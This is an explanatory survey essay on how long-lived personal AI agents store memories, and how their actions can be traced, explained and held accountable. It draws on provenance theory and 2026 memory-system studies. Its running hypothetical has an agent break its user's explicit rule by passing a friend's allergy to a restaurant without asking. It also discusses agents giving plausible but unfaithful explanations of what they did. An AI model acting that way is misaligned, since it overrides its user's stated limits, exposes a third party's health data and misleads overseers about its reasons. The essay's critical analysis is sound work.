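# Accountability and explainability of long-lived personal AI agents that accumulate knowledge about their users

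## What a long-lived personal agent is and what it keeps

A personal agent is software that chooses and carries out actions for one person, using knowledge about that person. It may book a table, move a meeting, pay a bill or chase a refund. A long-lived personal agent does this for months or years and builds up a store of notes, summaries, permissions and unfinished tasks. The store lets the agent act without asking its user for the same information each time. A note the user wrote in March can therefore determine what the agent does in October, even if the user has long forgotten it.

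Products that fit this description are recent. *nanoMuse* (Liu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) lists four launched in September 2026: Meta's Muse, Today (from a new company of the same name), Manus Cue and OpenAI's dots. All four rely on a computer in the vendor's cloud. Liu and colleagues, who are building an open-source counterpart to Muse, define a personal agent as one that works for weeks, partly while its user is away, and must account for its actions afterwards. To do this, it keeps a log and a ledger and lists its current permissions.

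*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, uses a different test. An agent qualifies if it keeps one identity across sessions and restarts, owns durable records that it can change, and can use those records in later actions. A program that wakes once a day therefore qualifies if yesterday's records shape today's action, while one that runs continuously but wipes its records between requests does not. The survey treats accountability over time (what the agent knew, when it knew it, why it acted, and how to repair the damage from a bad record) as an obligation that arises once the records have consequences, and that current systems often fail to meet. This seems better than making accountability part of the definition, because then an agent that kept no log would escape criticism by not counting as a personal agent.

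### From the Semantic Web to the personal agent

The idea goes back to *The Semantic Web* (Berners-Lee, Hendler and Lassila, 2001), which opens with a brother and sister, Pete and Lucy, whose mother needs physical therapy. Lucy's agent gets the prescribed treatment from the doctor's agent, looks for well-rated providers within 20 miles that the mother's insurance covers, and matches free appointments to both siblings' calendars. The plan would have Pete driving across town in rush hour, so he has his own agent search again with stricter preferences. The new plan comes with a warning that the clinic is not on the insurer's list, though the agent has verified its status by other means. Later, Pete has his agent explain how it found a provider missing from the list.

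That last detail, a single sentence in brackets, already shows a user asking for the reasons behind an action after it happened. Berners-Lee and his co-authors expected web pages to carry machine-readable definitions and rules of inference, so their kind of agent would have had explicit rules to cite, which most of the agents that arrived in 2026 lack.

Two years later the US defence research agency announced contracts for a related idea, an "enduring personalized cognitive assistant" (DARPA, 2003). The abilities it wanted included reasoning, learning from experience, taking advice and self-explanation. SRI International, a Californian research institute, received $22 million for the first phase of its part, the assistant CALO. According to SRI's own account, *Artificial intelligence*, the whole programme took five years, $150 million and more than 300 researchers. SRI spun Siri out of the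 work in 2007, Apple bought the company in 2010, and the assistant reached the iPhone in 2011. Siri was narrower than what DARPA had asked for. Liu and colleagues describe Siri and its rivals as assistants that answered a question and waited for the next.

In January 2025 James Hendler, who co-wrote the 2001 article, told a research seminar that the simple task at the start of the article was still out of reach. *Trust and Accountability in Knowledge Graph-Based AI for Self Determination*, by Domingue, Ibáñez and colleagues, records the talk. He spoke more than a year and a half before the products of 2026 appeared, so his assessment is little evidence of what agents can do now. A working group at the same seminar made a proposal that is more relevant to accountability.

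By then companies had released computer-using agents, programs that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. These agents immediately had to deal with personal data. OpenAI's Operator handed control back to the user whenever a task needed a log-in or payment details. In *Towards Computer-Using Personal Agents*, Bonatti, Domingue and colleagues (2025) proposed a compromise between full access and none. Their agent gets controlled access to a personal knowledge graph, which stores facts about the user as linked entries, and the user attaches machine-readable policies on how the agent may use them. In their scenario, Sam is cooking Thai food for Jane, who has a shellfish allergy. Sam's agent drops the recipes with shellfish, checks the rest against his timetable and his doctor's glucose limit, and asks Jane's agent what she might like. When Sam gets heartburn afterwards, he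 has the agent note that green curry may cause it. Bonatti and colleagues warn that an agent should not conclude from one bad evening that Thai food always causes heartburn. They don't explain how, or on whose authority, Sam's agent learned about Jane's allergy.

They list nine challenges for such agents:

- accountability and liability, that is, who or what is responsible when an agent does something unwanted, illegal or unethical;
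- explainability, traceability and provenance, so that a user can see how personal and outside data led to an action;
- interoperability of data, including sources the agent discovers on the fly;
- communication, negotiation and coordination between agents;
- security, privacy and policies, including whether the agent understands the user's rules and applies them correctly;
- trust, delegation and control over actions;
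- the user in the loop, meaning when to ask and how, without asking too often;
- self-improvement from the history the agent shares with its user;
- self-determination and alignment, where the agent might follow the user's rules, intentions or broader welfare, and these can come apart.

The proposal is a road map, with no working system or experiment, and it discusses accountability in only one sentence. Still, two items on its list are in tension, because an agent that improves by accumulating history gives its user more to trace and has more places where a rule can go wrong.

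### The model, its window and the parts around it

A current agent is built around a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. The model can only produce text on its own, so an agent runs the model in a loop. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the system interprets an instruction, selects an action, observes the outcome, updates its memory and repeats the cycle. For example, when the model's output calls for a booking, the surrounding software contacts the booking service and feeds the reply back to the model.

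The model can only take into account what is in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. Years of messages will not fit. A larger window helps less than one might expect, because models tend to make poor use of material in the middle of a long text, as Ding and colleagues note from earlier experiments. So the agent keeps most of its information outside the window and retrieves a small part for each task.

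Several modules, or replaceable parts, do this work. A summariser condenses old conversations. A retriever searches the store for entries that seem to match the task and copies them into the window. Tools reach calendars, mailboxes and shops. The language model is also a module, and the vendor can swap it for a newer one. The agent relies on these modules to act on what the user has told it, so a change to any of them can alter its behaviour even if the user's notes stay the same.

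Where the memory is stored also affects how easily a person can inspect and change it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes four places: the text in the window, the model's internal activations, an external store of separate entries, and the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A person can read, revise or delete entries in an external store one at a time. Once training has spread an experience across the weights, it is much harder to trace its source, let it expire or remove it. Activations are also hard to inspect, and they are tied to one particular model. An old entry in an external store can rank so low in retrieval that the agent behaves as if it were gone. But for a user who wants to know what her agent holds about her, external stores are by far the easiest to work with, and most of what follows concerns them.

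### Nadia's Friday dinner

One small example will run through the rest. Nadia has her agent book a Friday dinner for herself and her friend Omar. The agent leaves out seafood restaurants and books a table elsewhere. It holds three memory entries that might bear on the evening:

- M1, a saved note that Omar is allergic to shellfish;
- M2, a summary of a chat in March that says the same;
- M3, a calendar entry for Nadia's train.

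Nadia has also given the agent two rules in so many words:

- N1, never pay more than 100 euros without asking me;
- N2, never pass on anyone's health information.

While making the booking, the agent tells the restaurant about the allergy.

Ding and colleagues divide the life of a stored item into ten stages, and the dinner example includes most of them. In March the agent *observes* a conversation and *writes* something down. Ideally it then *validates* the new item by checking its source and the permission behind it before the item may influence anything. Ding and colleagues find that few systems treat validation as a separate step. The agent *organises* what it has, and here the summariser turns the chat into M2. When Nadia asks for a dinner, the retriever *retrieves* whatever looks relevant, and the agent *acts*.

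Four more stages come after the action. The agent *updates* an entry if Omar's doctor revises the diagnosis. It *forgets* an entry if Nadia wants it deleted, and it must then also delete M2 and any other derived record (an entry computed from other records), or the deleted fact remains in the summary. An *audit* reconstructs which entries the booking was based on. A *rollback* restores an earlier state of the memory and repairs the effects of the bad one.

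### Facts, episodes and standing permissions

The entries in such a store look alike, often just lines of text, but they do different jobs.

An episode records what happened at a certain time. In this case it is the March chat, with its date, its speakers and the tools the agent called. A fact is content extracted from an episode, here that Omar is allergic to shellfish. The fact is shorter and easier to use, but it leaves out the circumstances that would show whether Omar was talking about himself, joking, or reporting a suspicion that a test later ruled out.

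Preferences concern how the user wants the agent to behave. Ding and colleagues separate them from facts because the agent weighs a fact as evidence but applies a preference as a standing instruction. Suppose Nadia has picked quiet restaurants five times in a row and the agent has inferred that she likes them. This inferred preference can look the same in storage as N1 and N2, even though those are stated norms, meaning obligations or prohibitions that she has expressly laid down.

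Procedures are reusable routines, such as the steps that last worked on a booking site. The agent can execute a procedure directly, so a bad one does harm faster than a bad fact. If the site has since started charging a deposit, repeating last year's steps will spend money the user didn't intend to spend.

Permissions record what the agent may do, such as read the calendar, use the user's card or write to strangers. Liu and colleagues report that, according to Meta's own documents, a component outside the agent's reach grants permissions in Muse for one occasion, a session or a task, until a set time, or indefinitely. Indefinite permissions matter most in a long-lived agent because they outlast the user's reason for granting them.

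Open commitments are things the agent has started and must see through, such as the dinner reservation for Friday. If Omar falls ill, the agent should cancel the reservation. If Nadia cancels it by phone, the agent should stop treating the dinner as pending.

Huang and colleagues divide the same material differently, into memory about the user and memory of the agent's own experience. Nadia would probably think to check the first, but the booking routine belongs to the second and can affect the evening just as much. Neither category covers Omar, who is not the user and has no account with the agent, even though it stores a medical fact about him twice. Real agents probably keep information about other people too. In a copy of Muse's production instructions, Liu and colleagues found a map of the people and groups in the user's life, with a file for each. They caution that an agent's instructions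 are close to what the agent is, but not the same thing.

### How a record comes to authorise an action

An agent that keeps nothing between tasks can do harm only with what it is given for the current task. An agent that stores records can also do harm through those records, and this risk is the focus of Ding and colleagues' survey. The agent can use a stored preference to fill in the details of an order without anyone checking them. It can use a saved credential to open an account long after the user meant the access to end. It can also rely on a months-old summary over newer evidence because the summary matches its search better.

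Older designs for artificial minds stored facts and rules of action separately, and the architecture enforced the separation. In an agent built on a language model, both usually reach the context window as text, perhaps with a tag to tell them apart. When the retriever copies the allergy note, M1, into the window, the agent can use it both to choose a restaurant and to write the message to the restaurant. Nothing confines the note to the first use unless Nadia or the designers have attached a limit to it and something enforces that limit.

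Such authority can also grow gradually. Ding and colleagues describe a preference for fast checkout that turns, over many routine purchases, into permission to skip the confirmation step. Each purchase looks harmless, but the agent ends up treating the entry as permission for something the user never agreed to. N1 is the sort of rule the agent would stop following in this way.

For this reason Ding and colleagues put six questions to every stored item. Here they are, applied to the dinner.

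| Property | The question | In Nadia's case |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | What permits this item to influence an action? | Nadia saved M1, presumably so that the agent would avoid shellfish. She never said it might tell others. |
| Scope | For which user, task, tool, time or group may the agent use it? | Choosing meals with Omar, at a guess. Nothing in M1 sets a limit. |
| Mutability | Can it change, expire, fade or stay locked? | M3 is useless once the train has left. M1 should not fade merely because Omar has not come to dinner lately. |
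| Provenance | Which source, date and processing produced it? | M1 is a saved note. M2 went through a summariser, which may have dropped or altered something. |
| Recoverability | Can someone undo its effects, including later records and decisions? | The agent can cancel the table. It cannot make the restaurant unlearn the allergy. |
| Actionability | Is it evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment? | M1 is evidence. N1 and N2 are policies. The booking is a commitment. |

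The answers depend on one another. Nadia can hardly judge how much authority M2 should have without knowing where it came from, and all the answers need to be better for an item that can trigger a payment than for one that only informs a choice.

Ding and colleagues coded each of their 435 works by the stages and properties it covers. Retrieval appears in 269 works, writing in 200, auditing in 88, forgetting in 66 and rollback in 27, or about 6 per cent. Authority is the least covered of the six properties, with 72 works. None of the 435 works reports how often recovery from a faulty memory succeeds or what resources it takes.

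These figures count papers, so they measure attention and only loosely reflect capability. The survey presents them as scoping estimates. A second coder, working blind on 236 of the works, agreed fairly well with the first (0.82 on stages, 0.74 on properties), and the later searches specifically targeted governance, so the shortfall is probably not an artifact of the search. If anything, the rollback figure overstates the field's progress, because it combines restoring a stored fact, undoing a half-finished task and reversing an effect in the outside world, and the last is rarer than the total suggests. The imbalance is shrinking. The share of works that touch forgetting, auditing or rollback rose from 12 per cent for 2023 to 46 per cent for 2026, though the 2026 count is still incomplete.

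Ding and colleagues also consider the objection that this neglect may be sensible, since most of what an agent stores is disposable, a wrong preference is easy to overwrite, and a single user who trusts her own agent may not want an elaborate system of permissions. They accept this for records that really are short-lived, but not for records that an agent keeps and acts on with consequences. The dinner example supports them. It involves one user, a friendly purpose and an accurate note, yet a stranger still receives somebody else's medical information.

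### Four demands

Suppose Nadia finds out what the agent told the restaurant. She may reasonably ask four things of the agent, and an agent that can do one of them could still fail at another.

Nadia may ask the agent which information led to what it did. M1 and M2 have the same content, so either one, or both together, could have kept the seafood restaurants off the list. Perhaps neither did, and the agent would have picked the same place anyway. In every one of these cases, a language model can produce a fluent sentence that cites M1. Nadia needs a faithful explanation, one that names the factors that produced the behaviour.

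She may want to see what a change would do. If she deletes M1, the agent may still avoid seafood because of M2. If the vendor installs a new language model overnight, the agent may start to handle N2 differently even though every note is still in place. The way to find out is to run the agent again with one thing changed and compare what it does, which is called a counterfactual test.

Nadia may expect the agent to follow the rules she stated. Taken literally, N2 forbids what the agent did, since an allergy is health information and the rule covers Omar. She might have made an exception if she had thought of it, because the kitchen needs to know about the allergy to keep shellfish off Omar's plate. But she had not made one, and the agent could have asked her.

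Nadia may also want someone to answer for it. Accountability here means a relation in which one party must explain its conduct to another, who can judge it and impose consequences. Nadia has some power over the agent because she can withdraw a permission or stop paying the vendor, but Omar, who has the allergy, can't do either.

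## Tracing an action to its information sources

Nadia wants to know which information led her agent to that table, and to the message about Omar's allergy. To answer her, the agent needs provenance, the record of where an item came from and what happened to it on the way. Long before personal agents existed, database researchers worked on a narrower form of this problem, which was to identify the rows in a database that produced a given row in the answer to a query. Their exact definitions make it easier to see what is lost when a language model replaces the query.

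### Where-provenance and why-provenance

Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001), in *Why and Where*, distinguished two kinds of provenance. Where-provenance is the place in the source data from which a query copied a value. Why-provenance concerns the records that justify a result's presence, and they defined it using witnesses. A witness is a set of records that still produces the result when the query runs on those records alone. A witness is minimal if removing any record from it would lose the result.

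A record can be in an action's why-provenance without being in its where-provenance. Suppose Nadia's train gets in at 19:10 and the agent books for 19:45. The agent chose that time because of the train, so the calendar entry, M3, is in the why-provenance of the booking time. M3 is not in the where-provenance, because the agent copied nothing from it. Where-provenance matters more for the word "shellfish" in the message to the restaurant, because if Omar complains, he will want to know which record the agent copied his medical information from. If Nadia wants different dinners in future, she needs the why-provenance, because it identifies the records she would have to change.

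### The dinner as a derivation graph

Tracing a database query result to its source takes one step, but tracing the dinner back to a chat in March takes more. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a general vocabulary for describing such longer chains. In PROV, an entity is a thing with some content, such as a note or a message. An activity happens over a period of time, uses entities and generates new ones. An agent bears responsibility for an activity. Agents can be people, organisations or programs, so Nadia, the vendor and the summariser are all agents.

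In these terms the dinner looks like this:

| Activity | Uses | Generates | Agent (in PROV's sense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving a note | what Nadia typed | M1 | Nadia |
| Summarising, in March | the chat | M2 | the summariser, for the vendor |
| Adding the train | the ticket | M3 | Nadia |
| Retrieving | Nadia's request, M1, M2, M3 | the text in the context window | the retriever |
| Choosing and writing | that text, restaurant listings | a booking request and a message | the language model |
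| Booking | the booking request | the reservation | the booking tool |

The rows form a graph, because one activity uses what another generates. Tracing backwards from the message leads through the context window to the three entries, and from M2 to the March chat. Tracing forwards from the chat shows everything that needs checking if it turns out that Omar was joking.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) surveys 71 works on tracing what agents do. It builds on PROV and adds two relations that PROV lacks, "support" and "contradict". PROV records how one thing came from another, and M2 came from the March chat even if it misstates what was said there. To find out whether the chat supports M2, somebody has to compare their contents. Similarly, a false note can cause a booking without providing any support for it.

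### A formula for the booking

Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, turned why-provenance into algebra. Each record gets a variable, and the query combines the variables as it combines the records. Plus means that either record would do. Times means that the query needs both. Suppose a query returns a table at a restaurant without seafood, at a time Nadia can make, whenever some entry reports a guest's shellfish allergy and some entry gives her arrival. The provenance of the result is then

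(M1 + M2) · M3

This expands to M1 · M3 + M2 · M3, so the booking has two minimal witnesses: the saved note with the train, and the summary with the train.

The formula (M1 + M2) · M3 shows the effect of deleting a record when 0 stands for a missing record, 1 stands for a present one, and 1 + 1 counts as 1. Without M1, the result is (0 + 1) · 1 = 1, and the booking stands. If M3 is missing, or M1 and M2 are both missing, the result is 0 and the booking does not stand. The same formula can combine trust scores if plus takes the larger number and times takes the smaller. If M1, M2 and M3 have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, the booking scores 0.8. Both systems of values are semirings, which means that plus and times obey the usual laws but subtraction is not required.

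One can also replace a record in the formula with its source. M2 comes from the March chat, C. If Nadia typed M1 straight after the same chat, then M1 also rests on C, and the formula becomes (C + C) · M3, which simplifies to C · M3 under the yes-or-no reading. In that case, Nadia's agent has two records of the allergy but only one piece of evidence for it, so it should not treat the second record as confirmation of the first.

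This algebra is exact for queries that select, combine and merge rows. Each operation has a fixed meaning and depends only on its input rows, so setting M1 to zero gives the same result as deleting M1 and rerunning the query. Even conditions with "unless" require extensions to the algebra, because they depend on a record's absence.

A language model has no such operations. It processes everything in its context window together, and any part of the text may affect any part of the output. M1 and M2 may have more influence together than either has alone, their order may matter, and a second run on the same text may give a different output. The model might also have chosen the same restaurant without M1 or M2, because it was near the station, and then the right formula would be M3 alone. (M1 + M2) · M3 is therefore an idealisation of what the agent does. It is still useful because it predicts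 what will happen if Nadia deletes M1, and a counterfactual test can check that prediction.

### Stored, retrieved, used

When people say that an agent "used" memory M1, they may mean that the store held M1 on the day of the booking, that the retriever copied M1 into the context window, or that M1 affected what the agent did.

A log can prove the first two claims if the software around the model wrote it at the time, but it cannot prove the third. Wang and colleagues argue that this is because "M1 affected the booking" means that the booking would have gone differently without M1, and a record of what did happen cannot show that. Logging in finer detail, even word by word, doesn't help. They advise anyone building an auditable agent to log at the level of steps and put their remaining resources into the ability to replay runs and into people or models that judge, by a fixed standard, whether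 the evidence supports a claim. They make an exception for steps that the surrounding software starts by rule, as when a calendar alarm wakes the agent, because the log can record the cause directly.

The retrieval log still narrows down the possible sources. If M1 never entered the context window, it did not influence the action through the window, though a summary made from M1 might have. Omissions are harder to see. If the retriever missed both allergy entries and the agent booked an oyster bar, that failure would explain the booking, but a list of only the retrieved entries would not show it.

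Nadia could also ask the agent why it avoided seafood. If it names M1, she has what Wang and colleagues call a declared link. This is the weakest of their kinds of link, because a model may cite a passage it did not use or act on a memory it never mentions. Even the stronger kinds depend on the log being intact. Wang and colleagues reviewed descriptions of logging systems and found no mention of signatures or other protection against later changes to the logs. Such protection will matter if Nadia and the vendor disagree about what happened.

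### How summaries lose their origins

A summariser like the one that wrote M2 can cut the link to the source in several ways.

A memory system may discard the source of an entry. *Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) reports that a competing product, Memobase, deletes raw messages after processing them, so nobody can check an entry against them or extract it again. It also reports that Mem0 overwrites the old value when a fact changes, and that Mastra's system periodically rewrites its own log and drops what it classifies as superseded. Zhu and Wu are describing competitors, but their claims are specific enough for a buyer to check.

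A stored memory can also change the meaning of its source, even when the source survives. *Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) gives an example from a public test set. In the conversations, a woman named Sharon Brown hopes to found a sports academy and, separately, has a supportive circle of friends. The stored memory describes her as already building the academy with her friends' support, which combines two sourced details into a claim that has no source. In the same way, M2 could have recorded an allergy as fact when Omar only suspected it.

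Memories become less accurate as they are repeatedly rewritten. Liu and Zhao followed memories through rounds of extraction and consolidation, and counted how many had altered the time of an event and how many had turned a plan into a fact. When Google's Gemma wrote the memories, these rates rose from 8.4 and 15.8 per cent after the first extraction to 69.7 and 78.1 per cent by the fourth round. With Alibaba's Qwen, both passed 90 per cent. Other things also varied between rounds, so the figures show a trend but don't isolate its cause. Still, an agent that consolidates its memory every night for years will go through far more than four rounds.

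### Does the named source support the memory?

An obvious remedy is to make the summariser attach its sources to each entry. Liu and Zhao tested how reliable these attachments are. Their procedure, DerivAudit, judges each stored memory twice, first against only the passages attached to it, and then against those plus up to 12 more that a keyword search finds earlier in the conversation. It excludes anything said after the agent wrote the memory. It also excludes other stored memories drawn from the same conversation, for the same reason that C + C equals C above. Two language models judge each part of the memory independently, and a third judgement settles disagreements. People who reviewed a sample agreed with 96 per cent of the labels.

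They applied this to 400 unedited memories. Half came from LoCoMo, a set of ten very long dialogues on which many memory systems are tested, and half from HaluMem-Medium, which tests for invented memories. The attached passages were insufficient for 42.5 per cent of the LoCoMo memories and 51 per cent of the HaluMem-Medium ones. The wider search found support for about 60 per cent of these, so the most common fault was an incomplete citation on a true memory. Between 17 and 21 per cent of all the memories remained unsupported, although some of those may have support that the keyword search missed.

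Even among memories whose citations were sufficient, 25 of 107 in LoCoMo and 14 of 94 in HaluMem needed several passages together. The algebra represents this joint support as a product. A checker that examines one passage at a time will reject these memories because no single passage is enough.

Liu and Zhao tested whether a checking model could keep unsupported memories out of the store. Of the 400 memories, 391 received a definite label, and 78 of those were labeled unsupported. Liu and Zhao had three models decide which memories to admit. The table shows the share of unsupported memories that the models admitted.

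| Checking model | Attached passages only | With wider history | With wider history, checking each part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 84.6% | 80.8% | 76.9% |
| Gemma | 66.7% | 76.9% | 59.0% |
| Llama | 83.3% | 89.7% | 88.5% |

These results are poor. The improvement for Qwen could be due to chance, and the additional history by itself made Gemma and Llama perform worse. It did reduce the opposite error, discarding true memories. With the wider history, Gemma kept 95.5 per cent of the true memories that had incomplete citations, up from 58 per cent.

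Liu and Zhao call the underlying difficulty the distributed-evidence paradox. True memories often draw on several conversations, but several plausible fragments also make a false combination look true. When they replaced the plausible fragments with irrelevant text of the same length, the Qwen checker accepted 10 per cent or less of false memories, down from 65 to 88 per cent depending on the checking method. Stricter checking can also lead a model to reject valid memories. When Gemma was asked to confirm four additional true details, the share of valid memories it accepted fell from 93.3 per cent to 2.6 per cent. The three models tested are mid-sized open models, and a stronger checker may do better.

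### Building the source into the memory

Two systems from 2026 are designed to link memories to their sources. MemIR does this when the agent writes a memory, and Agent Zero Memory does it mainly when the agent reads one.

*Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem with storing memories as flat text. In one example, a user asks how many screenplays Joanna has written, and the store mentions her "first screenplay", a later project and a recent work. An agent that can't tell whether these are three works or stages of one will miscount. The paper's system, MemIR, therefore stores three types of item: spans, which are verbatim pieces of the conversation; cues, which are names, times and topics that help the search; and claims, which are statements of fact written by a language model. Only claims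 may count as true, and every claim and cue must link to at least one span. When a search finds a span or a cue, MemIR retrieves the claims linked to it and discards the hit if there are none. The answering model then receives a short list of claims with their spans and dates, and is instructed to report insufficient evidence if the list isn't enough to answer the question.

In Nadia's case, M2 would be a claim with a pointer to Omar's actual words. "Omar" would be a cue and could never be mistaken for a fact about him.

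Jin and colleagues compared MemIR with a dozen other memory systems on LoCoMo's 1,540 questions, using another language model to grade the answers. With GPT-4.1-mini, MemIR scored 89.5 on questions that need one fact and 84.6 on questions about time, while the best rival scores were 87.4 and 80.7. On questions that combine several facts, it scored 70.2, behind four rivals, the best of which scored 74.8. On BEAM-100K, a harder test with 20 much longer histories, MemIR averaged 48.3 and the next best system averaged 40.7. Its score for resolving contradictions was low, at 32.3, but well above the best rival's 20.6.

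MemIR guarantees that a claim has a source, but Jin and colleagues' rule requires only that at least one span be listed as support. The Sharon Brown memory could meet that requirement. DerivAudit checks whether the listed spans support the claim.

Agent Zero Memory, a commercial system, keeps a timeline of events, a graph of people and projects, and longer-lasting notes about the user. Each item carries its origin, an unchangeable creation date, and a pointer to the evidence. The system adds corrections beside the old value instead of replacing it. It searches the three stores in parallel and applies what Zhu and Wu call a citation lock to the results. Under this rule, an answer may cite only items that the reading model opened, and each claim must have support from at least one cited item. If the model can't meet these requirements, it must decline to answer.

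Their conclusion that fabrication is "structurally excluded" is too strong. The software can enforce the first condition, because it gives the model no way to cite an unopened item. The second condition requires a judgement about meaning, and they describe no mechanism that guarantees it. Taken literally, the second condition is also wrong, because it asks for one item per claim and so excludes claims that need two items together. The lock proves that the agent retrieved the cited item, but not that the item affected the answer.

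Zhu and Wu report high scores of 95.6 per cent on LongMemEval, a test of 500 questions about past sessions, where the best rival had 94.9, and 93.6 per cent on LoCoMo, where Mem0 had 92.5. The lead on LongMemEval amounts to fewer than four questions in a single run. Zhu and Wu took the rivals' figures from the rivals' own tests and acknowledge that this is not a controlled comparison. Scores can depend heavily on the set-up. Mem0 scored between 48 and 71 on the four types of LoCoMo question when Jin and colleagues tested it with a different model and quite possibly a different version. In Zhu and Wu's controlled experiments, changing the language model moved accuracy on LongMemEval by at most 3.4 points, and changing the search method moved it by at most 1.8. They did not test the system with the citation lock switched off, so its contribution is unknown.

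More fundamentally, these benchmarks score answers. An agent can give the right answer and point to the wrong source, and lose nothing.

### What the survey finds missing for memory

Wang and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the field's benchmarks. Their catalogue has 25 benchmark entries, and only two, LoCoMo and the newer MemoryArena, are for memory. Neither evaluates whether an agent can trace a memory to its source, or whether the memory is still valid, agrees with newer evidence, or caused a later action. No benchmark in the catalogue covers the whole chain from evidence to action. Four useful measures of a trace also have no agreed definition: how complete it is, how accurate it is, how many real dependencies it captures, and whether its dates are consistent. Accuracy is the hardest to define because one run can have several defensible graphs. If M1 and M2 were both in the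 context window, annotators may reasonably disagree about whether the booking depended on M2.

They also compare memory systems and security tools in eleven groups. Every memory system they examined supports writing and retrieval at least partly, but none fully handles conflicts between memories or checks a memory against its evidence. Security programs that watch the flow of information from outside do better, but they only establish what a memory did during the current run. They keep no history of the memory itself, so the result is lost when the session ends. For Nadia, such a tool might show on Friday that the allergy note reached the message to the restaurant, but it could no longer show this in October.

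This review is selective. It began with 15 works and followed citations, without a second coder, and it warns that something missing from its tables may still exist. The comparison omits MemIR and Agent Zero Memory. Both would improve the record on sources, and Agent Zero Memory would also improve it on history because it keeps old values, but neither shows which of the retrieved information an agent used.

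### Does full provenance cost too much?

An agent that records the origin of everything may accumulate more records than it can manage. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that finer traces require more storage and annotation work, add complexity, and raise privacy concerns.

Storage is the least of these. Zhu and Wu's most accurate configuration read about 12,000 tokens (word fragments) per question, very roughly 50 kilobytes of text. An agent that answered 50 such questions a day and saved all the text it read would store less than a gigabyte a year. Saving only pointers to the entries would take a small fraction of that space.

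Model calls use more resources. Zhu and Wu cite a measurement by Mem0's developers that a competing system, Zep, used over 600,000 tokens to take in a single LoCoMo conversation. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that writing typed memories takes additional computation but don't report how much. Much of this computation goes into extracting and organising facts, which most memory systems do anyway, so saving the pointer alongside the fact adds little.

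Keeping old values need not slow reading either. Qin and Lu (2026), in *Memory of Memory*, describe a store that never deletes a replaced value. If a runner's best time over five kilometres improves from 27:12 to 25:50, the agent normally sees only the new time, while the old one stays in the store, linked as superseded, in case somebody asks for it. In their tests, this store matched the accuracy of the strongest retrieval system with about a quarter of the text to read. They attribute that saving to fetching single turns of conversation, so it isn't evidence for the value of provenance, but it does show that a store can keep a full history without filling the context window. The links also let the system skip superseded turns, which cut outdated answers to questions about changed facts from 19.4 to 10.9 per cent.

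Replays require the most computation, since testing the effect of each entry takes another run, but they aren't needed for every action. An agent can keep pointers for every action, save the full text when it spends money or shares information with a third party, and replay a run only when its user asks.

Privacy is the more serious objection. If the agent saves the whole window each time, Omar's allergy is recorded in M1, in M2 and in the trace of every dinner for which the retriever fetched either one. Saving pointers instead avoids the copies, but once Nadia deletes M1, pointers to it stop working and the agent can no longer show what it read.

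## When an explanation is true of the agent's behaviour

Suppose the agent has kept a complete log of the Friday booking, and Nadia asks, "Why no seafood?" The agent could read her the whole log without answering her question. She expected a seafood restaurant and wants to know what made the agent choose a different kind.

### Why this and not that

An explanation, in the sense used here, answers the question "why this and not that?" The idea comes from Tim Miller's review of social-science research on how people explain things to each other, which *Explaining in Time* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2021) summarises. Miller found that a why-question carries an implicit contrast, and that a good answer picks out a few causes based on what the listener needs to understand. If Nadia wants to know why the booking wasn't at an oyster bar, the answer may be Omar's allergy, but if she had in mind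 the fish restaurant by the station, the answer may be that it was full. Both can be correct explanations of the same booking.

Arnold and his co-authors, who work on robots, separate the causes of an action from its purpose and its justification. A robot that drops a cup may have fumbled it or wrongly believed that its user told it to let go. The two cases look the same to an onlooker but need different remedies. A justification gives reasons why the act was right, and those reasons can be good even if they had no part in causing it.

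Here are four replies the agent might give to Nadia's question.

| Kind of reply | Wording | How it relates to the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the trace | "I read three entries, ran one search and booked the second result." | True if the log contains those steps. |
| Explanation | "Omar is allergic. Otherwise I would have booked the oyster bar." | True if the allergy notes changed the choice. |
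| Justification | "Shellfish could make Omar ill, so it was right to avoid it." | Sound if the allergy is real, whatever moved the agent. |
| Plausible story | "Omar is allergic. Otherwise I would have booked the oyster bar." | False, because the notes made no difference. |

The true explanation and the merely plausible one have the same wording, so Nadia needs evidence from outside the reply to tell which one she has been given.

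### Reasons, rules and both together

Langley's *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency* (2019) names three abilities that people tend to confuse. An agent has explainable agency if it can give the reasons for its activities when asked. It has normative agency if it follows the norms of its society as far as possible, and justified agency if it also explains its activities in terms of those norms. In Langley's example, a man drives a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital, running red lights and mounting the pavement on the way. Afterwards he can name the laws he broke and explain why he thought a life mattered more.

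Nadia's agent could have the first ability without the others. If asked why it told the restaurant about the allergy, it might answer that the kitchen needed to keep shellfish off Omar's plate. That could be the true reason, but the message would still break N2, Nadia's rule against passing on health information. To justify the message in Langley's sense, the agent would itself have to bring up N2 and explain what outweighed it.

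Langley also argued that a plausible rationalisation after the fact should not count as an explanation when nobody can interpret how the agent decides. He wanted agents to generate their reasons while choosing, store them, retrieve the relevant ones when someone asks, and communicate only what is needed to answer the question. He concluded that opaque policies learned from large training sets would not suffice, which would rule out the language model in every current personal agent. His standard seems right, since a reason that played no part in a choice doesn't explain it. Whether a trained model can ever meet the standard is an empirical question, and researchers have since run experiments on it.

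### How CALO explained itself

CALO, the assistant that the US defence research agency funded in the 2000s, came close to what Langley later asked for. *Explaining Task Processing in Cognitive Assistants That Learn* (McGuinness, Glass and colleagues, 2007) describes its explanation system, ICEE (Integrated Cognitive Explanation Environment).

CALO ran its tasks through a program called SPARK, which used a belief-desire-intention (BDI) design. A BDI agent stores separate data for its beliefs, its desires and what it has committed to doing. It acts by running procedures, each with conditions for starting and stopping. People wrote some of CALO's procedures, and CALO learned others wholly or in part.

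In McGuinness and colleagues' example, an agent buying a laptop must get three quotes, then get an approval form signed, then send the order to purchasing. ICEE responds when the user interrupts to ask why the agent is seeking approval.

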